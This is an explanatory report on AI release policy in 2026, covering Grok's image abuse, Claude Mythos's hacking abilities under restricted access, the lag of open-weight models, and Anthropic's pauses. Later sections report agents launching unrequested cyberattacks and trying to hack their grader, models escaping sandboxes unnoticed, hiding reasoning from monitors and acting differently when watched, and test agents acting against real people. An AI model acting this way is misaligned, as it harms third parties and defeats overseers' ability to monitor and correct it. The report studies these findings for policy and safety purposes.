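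The timing supports this reading, at least for Britain's new offence and the EU ban. But much of the response dealt only with harm the release had caused. The national blocks and X's restrictions made Grok safer than in early January but did nothing about ClothOff. Society benefits only from the measures that also work against other tools, and nine of the ten largest were still running in December.

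The other reading is that xAI could have foreseen the harm, so it had nothing to learn from the release. Six years of nudifiers had shown what people would do with such a feature, and the reports about Grok itself were seven months old. Other companies had already built safeguards. *Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before generating an image and that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content. CIR found that abuse of both was far less visible. This may be partly because ChatGPT shows its images privately, while Grok posted them in public.

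A small test would probably have revealed that Grok produced sexualised images of children. They made up about one in 200 images in CCDH's sample, so a test of 600 similar images would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. At Bouchaud's lower rate, the test would have needed about 2,000 images, which Grok posted every few minutes at its peak. xAI's own testers might not have requested such images, but the company could have reviewed the requests its users had been making since May.

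Both readings can be true, because one is about what made governments act and the other is about what xAI knew, but they lead to different conclusions about the release. Even if public outrage brought the EU ban forward, that outrage came from harm to the women and children in the photographs, most of whom had never asked Grok for anything. Lawmakers could have acted on the evidence from the older tools, and before giving the feature to everyone on X, xAI could have added the filters its competitors were already using.

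## Claude Mythos and the hacking wave of 2026: how long restricted access lasts

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the public. By Anthropic's account, it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Unlike Grok, which had suddenly made an old capability easy to use, Mythos Preview introduced a new one. Access was limited to just over 50 organisations, most of which made or maintained important software.

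Anthropic expected others to catch up soon and wanted defenders to fix as much software as they could first. By November anyone could download a Chinese model that matched a later version of Mythos in hacking tests.

### The gain over earlier models

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Another had existed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, where automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

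An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner would not allow. Serious attacks often combine several exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic most, because the model could assemble a complete attack from separate flaws. The paper calls this ability a step-change over earlier models and one of the main reasons for the limited release.

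Experts could already do some of this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis from IAPS, describes how Mythos Preview chained four flaws to break through a browser's protections, which Anthropic said would have taken specialists weeks. It also notes that researchers using targeted prompts had gotten older models to write sophisticated exploits in hours, and that weaker models inside purpose-built software had outperformed stronger ones. By the rule of thumb for separating the two increments, part of the gain was in access, because the new model needed less expert help.

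Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months earlier. It was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

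The gain looks moderate in the average but large in the completed attacks. To control the entire network, an attacker must complete the last step as well as the first 16. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

However, the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, and that nobody could yet say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

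### Who had access and what they repaired

Anthropic called the programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

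When Anthropic announced the project, maintainers had already fixed the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and a chain of flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which it could use later to prove what it had known without revealing the details now. It promised to release those details once the flaws were fixed.

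Repairs lagged behind the thousands of discoveries. A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that does not break anything else, and send it to users, who then have to install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but many of the later steps still depended on people.

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic intended its restrictions on models of this class to be temporary. In April it said it would develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous answers, and would try them first on a less risky Opus model. It now sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards, while only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos. According to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Fable 5 was publicly available by early June, about two months after Anthropic announced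 Mythos Preview.

Classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, account for part of the difference. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models whose classifiers block less. The members of Project Glasswing moved to Specialized Access, one of its three tiers.

With GPT-3 or GPT-4, a customer either had access to the model or did not. Anthropic can now set access separately for each capability. A Fable user who wants help with a spreadsheet benefits fully from a better model, but one who wants an exploit may get no more help than before. The number of users in the exposure formula can therefore be in the millions for one kind of use and in the hundreds for another.

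Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, which weakens this arrangement. A shop owner testing whether strangers can get past her website's login page may send the same request as an attacker. Allowing the request helps the attacker, while blocking it means the owner has to find any flaws some other way. Approving customers in advance lets Anthropic judge the person instead of the wording. But small organisations may never apply, and an approved customer can resell access or lose a password.

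The split also makes test scores harder to interpret. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that both American models were scored on a different index as deployed systems with fallbacks. If the CyberGym scores were obtained the same way, they show what an ordinary customer could get, and Fable's score may understate what the underlying model could do for a Mythos customer.

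### The buffer and the chain from model to harm

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders an adaptation buffer. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, counts this buffer from when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI. It can begin before anyone has built the dangerous system, if tests or forecasts give a clear enough warning. The buffer gets longer when better forecasts start it earlier or delayed releases end it later.

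Toner expects every such buffer to end because the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. A government can keep watching the most advanced projects, which will always need huge computing clusters, but a task that once needed such a cluster may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

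*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps and identifies an intervention that can come just before each one. The table applies this scheme to hacking.

| Step | Intervention before it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development: someone builds the capability | Development | Training a model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion: other people can use it | Diffusion | Giving it only to selected defenders |
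| Use: someone starts an attack | Avoidance | International agreements to prosecute attackers |
| Initial harm: the attack succeeds | Defence | Repairing flaws and sharing warnings |
| Impact: the damage spreads | Remedy | Backup systems, rapid repair and compensation |

Bernardi and colleagues call the first two interventions capability-modifying, because they change what AI can do or who can use it. The other three are forms of adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability that is already available. Project Glasswing combined the two by limiting diffusion while its partners worked on defence.

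The later interventions multiply one another's effects. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $100 million. Cheap AI then triples the number of attempts. If software updates halve the success rate and backups cut the cost of each success by a third, the total stays at $100 million, though neither measure would have been enough alone.

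Adaptation becomes more important over time because cheaper training makes restriction harder. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models by 2024 with more computation than was used to train GPT-3. A government trying to control that level of capability would have had to supervise all of them, and the number was growing.

### How long the buffer lasts

Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so the lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how long restricted access lasts.

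On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in general abilities. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to reach that score, had done so 93 days before Raschka's measurement. When Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

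Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months behind closed models across general abilities since January 2026. The lag is longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap was broadly unchanged.

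| Source | Abilities tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

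The difference between three months and six to seven comes partly from timing, because Barry measured the lag before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out and Raschka measured it afterwards. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is also further behind in hacking than in general ability. Its general score matches a Claude model from September, while its results in AISI's simulated attacks match Claude Mythos 5, from June.

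Task length probably explains more. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and carry out dozens of steps. A general index that gives less weight to long tasks would show a smaller gap. AISI considers the simulation evidence weaker because it has only a few simulations.

Open-weight models may also do better on tests their developers can study in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Barry's and AISI's longer estimates may therefore be closer to the lag a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

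The dates give a more direct estimate for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 211 days later. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted at most about seven months from the announcement. The first partners had a few more weeks because they started using the model before the announcement.

The buffer may have been shorter for some kinds of attack. In August Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, but by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 among open-weight models. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

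Tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, suggest that open-weight models had not yet closed the gap with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on AISI's simulated attack but did not get as far as Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Some commentators thought the gap had already closed, including Uren (2026), who argued this in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Uren was right that open-weight models were catching up, but made the claim some months too early.

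### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

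Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Security professionals had built such tools to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools.

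The NCSC found that these attacks were faster and cheaper than before and that the agents searched more thoroughly than people do. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools didn't let a typical attacker do anything they couldn't do before. The attacks were also easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

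The rise therefore resulted mostly from an accessibility increment. An old password or an unprotected connection that nobody had noticed for years became worth looking for once an agent could check thousands of systems at little cost. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could keep its most striking ability, finding unknown flaws, from attackers, but it could not stop them from using weaker models on well-known flaws.

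The timing does not prove that open-weight models caused the rise. Attackers also had better agent software by autumn, and organisations may have reported more AI-assisted attacks because they were looking for them. The NCSC names the open models, the resold access and the tools together, but does not say how much each contributed. The resold access is a particular problem for a policy of restriction because it let some attackers use closed models without passing any check.

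Meanwhile, newer models were extending what AI could do, and the next buffer had begun before most organisations had dealt with the last one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two models had completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, even though AISI had not planted a flaw in it. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

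### Whether defenders used the time

Software makers used the buffer to issue fixes at record rates over the summer. The NCSC had told organisations to get ready for these fixes in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*. So many critical flaws were disclosed in October that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took reports of exhausted emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing more software. He expected the number of disclosed flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off.

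The organisations that run the software did less well. If good practice would have prevented nearly all the autumn attacks, many victims had not done what security agencies had recommended for years. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gave one reason why AI did not help attackers and defenders equally. Attackers can release an autonomous agent into someone else's network, but automated defences are not yet reliable enough for organisations to trust them on their own networks.

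Publishing the code of a fix can help attackers for a short time, because it reveals where the flaw was. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before the updates reached users, at about $1,000 per release. Users used to be fairly safe between the publication of a fix and its installation, because writing an exploit took skill and effort.

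Installing fixes quickly is also risky, because a poorly tested fix can take down the system it is supposed to protect. A hospital that installs every update within hours risks an outage, but waiting a month to test them leaves it open to attack. During a wave of fixes, its staff have to make this choice far more often.

A simple model shows why a buffer of a few months helps some organisations much more than others. Let h be the time in which half of the remaining users install a fix. After t months, the share who have not installed it is

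2^(−t/h)

Suppose the buffer lasts seven months and developers need three of them to find and repair a flaw, leaving four for installation. For a browser that updates itself, h might be one month, so 6% of users would still be vulnerable when the buffer ended. For hospital equipment, h might be six months, and 63% would be vulnerable. Three more months of restricted access would reduce the hospital figure to 45%. Halving h to three months instead would reduce it to 40%.

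These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a longer restriction is a poor substitute for faster repairs. Most of Project Glasswing's known partners were large companies that could find and fix flaws in their own products. Toner's proposals for a buffer go further and include training for the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, help changing their security practices, and plans for recovering from a major attack. This work would help the organizations that are slowest to make repairs, where much of the remaining risk lies.

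### The case against restriction

Restricted access favours the organisations that receive it. Anthropic chose the launch partners, and nearly all of them were large American companies. They could secure their products months before smaller competitors and foreign firms could use the same model. The public gets some of the benefit, because billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the programme also included open-source maintainers. But a regional hospital or a small software company outside the programme had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its software.

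Restriction also limits outside scrutiny. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and safety, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling. Most researchers could read the document but could not repeat the tests. AISI's evaluation partly made up for this, and it reported limits that a reader of the launch announcement might have missed. With fewer users, Anthropic also had fewer chances to discover rare faults, like those found in GPT-4o, than a public release would have given it.

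Restricted models can also leak. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Customers can pass on access without stealing any weights, as the illegal resellers did in autumn. Even perfect security does not keep a capability scarce if other companies build models that have it. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similarly large jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview.

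Governments could try to enforce restrictions more strictly, but that would take great effort. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, whereas copying a model whose weights are already public requires no comparable material.

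These objections are strongest against permanent control. Toner opposes it but supports keeping new models private for a while so that defenders can prepare. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws as the maintainers while many systems still had no fix. The record of the following seven months supports a short restriction, but it does not show that access had to be limited to so few organisations.

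Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run the project. That body could admit more small and foreign defenders and let outside researchers check Anthropic's claims. It could do little to lengthen the buffer, because it would not control when Moonshot AI or Z.ai released their next weights.

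## Autumn 2026: capability growing inside companies while release is held back

Claude Mythos Preview at least reached about 50 organisations outside Anthropic. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time, but was still developing and using unreleased models internally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also asking the whole industry to slow down.

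### Why Amodei wants slower growth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next models. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

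*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. Withholding them from the public therefore did not prevent the attack.

Amodei's proposals changed accordingly. In his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines a law that would also cover how companies develop AI. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his suggestion to block "the training or deployment" of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

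He still rejects a complete stop. He thinks it would be infeasible, would give up great benefits, and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

### Three delays at Anthropic

In November Amodei also described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Three of its measures are easy to confuse.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay, which runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. It is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow.

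Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. The pause has no set end date, but Amodei said it would last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

The third measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

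| Measure | What it holds back | What can continue | Increment it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The next generation of models | Post-training and other research | Capability |
| Release pause | Public access to new models | Training and internal use | Accessibility |
| 14-day wait | A new model's use in building stronger ones | Other uses of it, and research with older models | Capability |

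Only the release pause directly affects what customers can use now. News coverage sometimes confused it with the pretraining delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but Amodei said they apply to pretraining.

Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This also restricts access, but for employees, who may be using the model for the highest-stakes work.

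### How much time the delays gain

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

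Both can be right. A six-week delay may put a company behind a competitor but barely change when the dangerous capability arrives, because research and development continue. Lifland estimates that the date that matters for safety moves back by about 5% to 7% of the delay.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies again to every new model that advances the frontier. Lifland's group estimated its effect on two milestones, assuming that Anthropic keeps the policy throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei has suggested that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the group modelled that too.

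| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

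Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making sacrifices elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers are better evidence of a change in priorities than the delay is, since a gap between training runs can occur for ordinary reasons.

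Lifland wants much more than this, starting with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry to get competitors to adopt better safety practices, because this also leads them to build stronger models. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

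### OpenAI's position

A year earlier, OpenAI had already treated the two kinds of increment differently, supporting wide access to existing capabilities while being open to limiting new ones. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that AI at about its 2025 level should "diffuse everywhere", with little additional regulation. It also raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

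In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared metric, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. If L is its average prediction error, measured in natural logarithms, then

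perplexity = e^L

A model with an error of 2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Cutting the error to 1.9 lowers the perplexity to 6.7. Developers can often predict this error before a large training run, as they did with GPT-4, which would help them stay below an agreed limit.

Such a limit would directly constrain capability increments from pretraining. It would be less effective on gains from post-training, such as those from DeepSeek's reward method, because that training does not aim to predict text better. Companies kept to a fixed perplexity would have a reason to put more effort into post-training.

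### Why lessons from weaker models may fail

OpenAI's original argument for iterative deployment was that developers could learn from weak systems while the stakes were low. Amodei thinks developers could have learned little about alignment from the models of 2023, because those models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks calls for a pause made little sense then. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

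On this argument, the size of a capability increment matters because a stronger model may have faults that its predecessor was too weak to show, and may also defeat the methods developers used to check the predecessor. Giving the same model to more people creates neither risk, though it may reveal faults that were already there.

On 2 December, AISI published evidence for the second problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. This works best if the monitored model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult.

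AISI tested how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out the steps. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested solved problems that would take about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and they differ almost sevenfold. A monitor that relies on written steps could therefore miss far more complicated planning than before.

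Recent models were also better at leaving specified information out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, which customers would not get.

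Tests are becoming less reliable because models often suspect they are being tested. AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in a pre-release alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in those cases might not carry over to real work. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

### What has carried over

凤凰网 reports that the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and that AISI still considers monitoring useful. The newest model AISI tested was DERWENT, whose developer AISI has not named. It escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, less often than Mythos 5.2 but more often than earlier models.

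AISI had also foreseen the general trend in a May 2026 report on how AI systems might become harder to oversee, which was based on what it knew of earlier models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

Older successes show a similar pattern. OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's error in predicting text, but could not forecast all of its abilities. Later, replaying old conversations showed the direction of most behaviour changes between GPT-5 models, but badly underestimated one kind of deception. Post-training with human ratings, which OpenAI used on GPT-3, remained useful for much stronger models. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, accepts that in practice safeguards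 solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Many of these lessons held because developers applied them to a model only somewhat stronger than the one they had studied. The scaling curve held over a much wider range, but it predicted only the model's error. None of this shows that a model will behave well once it can recognise a test and hide its reasoning. Amodei's own plan also depends on lessons carrying over, because studying current models for another two years would be pointless if nothing learned from them applied to their successors. So the evidence supports small capability increments with enough time between them to check which methods still work.

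Some precautions depend less on the model. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside the limits of their task, and it paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made by October, including monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. Cutting a test computer off from the internet remains useful when the next model arrives, provided that model cannot get around the restriction.

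### When release stops and development continues

While Anthropic pauses releases and continues its internal work, the gap between its internal and released models can grow without customers seeing it. In a hypothetical example, a company's best internal model starts at 100 on a capability scale and improves by 10% a month. The company either releases its latest model every two months or releases nothing until month six.

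| Month | Best internal model | Public model with regular releases | Public model with one late release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 121 | 121 | 100 |
| 4 | 146 | 146 | 100 |
| 6 | 177 | 177 | 177 |

Regular releases raise the capability available to the public in three steps of 21%, while one late release leaves it unchanged for six months and then raises it by 77% in a day. The company's capability increments are the same in both cases.

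The accessibility increment can grow too. If the company gains 5% more users a month, a release delayed by six months will reach 34% more people than an immediate one. The cost of running a given level of capability also falls, by about 72% in six months at the rate Roodman and Bye found. A capability that would first have gone to paying subscribers might therefore reach free users on the day it is released.

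Faults may also build up between releases. Suppose each of the company's 100 safeguards has a 5% chance of failing with each month of progress. After two months, about ten will have failed, and the company can repair them before the next release. After six months without testing or repairs, about 26 will have failed. The total is no larger than with regular releases, but the company has to find and fix the failures all at once, and some may make others worse.

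A careful company would keep testing and repairing its internal models during the pause, so that it could release a much safer product in month six than in month zero. That is the purpose of Anthropic's pause. The drawback is that the public faces a larger step in capability at release, and whether the pause is worth it depends on how well the company uses the time.

Slowing development as well as release would shrink the gap. If all progress inside the company stopped for six of the 26 weeks, the final step would be about 55% instead of 77%. Anthropic's pretraining delay reduces the step by much less, because other research continues.

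OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, so a gap between internal and public models is not new. But in 2022 an internal model could do far less of the research on its successor than one can in 2026. With recursive self-improvement, the unreleased model may be making the gap grow faster.

### What employees fear

Mills interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

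These sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Two dozen interviews cannot show what share of thousands of employees agree. The size of the gap is easier to believe because some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

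Employees were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Mills describes a version in which outsiders could buy products built on the models for business, science or mathematics. The public would benefit from what a model produces without direct access to it, much as mathematicians can read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using the model that produced it. The developer would decide which uses to offer.

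Anthropic replied to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that internal models can be dangerous, since unreleased models did the damage. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, provided nobody steals the weights. But the model can still act against its developer's wishes, and employees may be giving it access to code, computing power and research that no customer would have.

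OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees still feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Keeping new models internal would reduce the income from them, but it could also give a company a large advantage that few outsiders could examine.

### Learning without the public

If most people can't use the newest models, someone else has to find the models' faults. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among those now working inside Anthropic.

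Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Users can't do any of this. They could notice GPT-4o's flattery, for example, but only someone inside OpenAI could see that a new reward signal had contributed to it. An embedded evaluator might have questioned the change before launch. Evaluators can also find out how employees use an unreleased model and whether a company has actually paused as promised, which would settle the doubts about Anthropic's pretraining delay.

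They are much less useful for finding rare faults. To be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-a-million fault, a team must read three million conversations, which would take ten people more than four years at 200 conversations each per day. Software can read them all much faster, but it may miss a problem that nobody has set it up to detect, as happened with signs of distress among ChatGPT's users.

The conversations would also come from people who don't represent the public. Employees of an AI company mostly know what a model is, and probably use it more for programming and research than for comfort after a bereavement. Their use can't show whether a lonely teenager will become dependent on the model, or how a fraudster will get around its safeguards. Larger trials with volunteers could answer some of these questions, but such a trial is already a limited release.

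Incident reports can help companies learn from each other's failures. Other testers can learn which precautions to take from AISI's account of its own incident in August, and Amodei responded to OpenAI's incident by urging every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. He wants the law to require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. Such reports may give outsiders their first sign of what an unreleased model can do.

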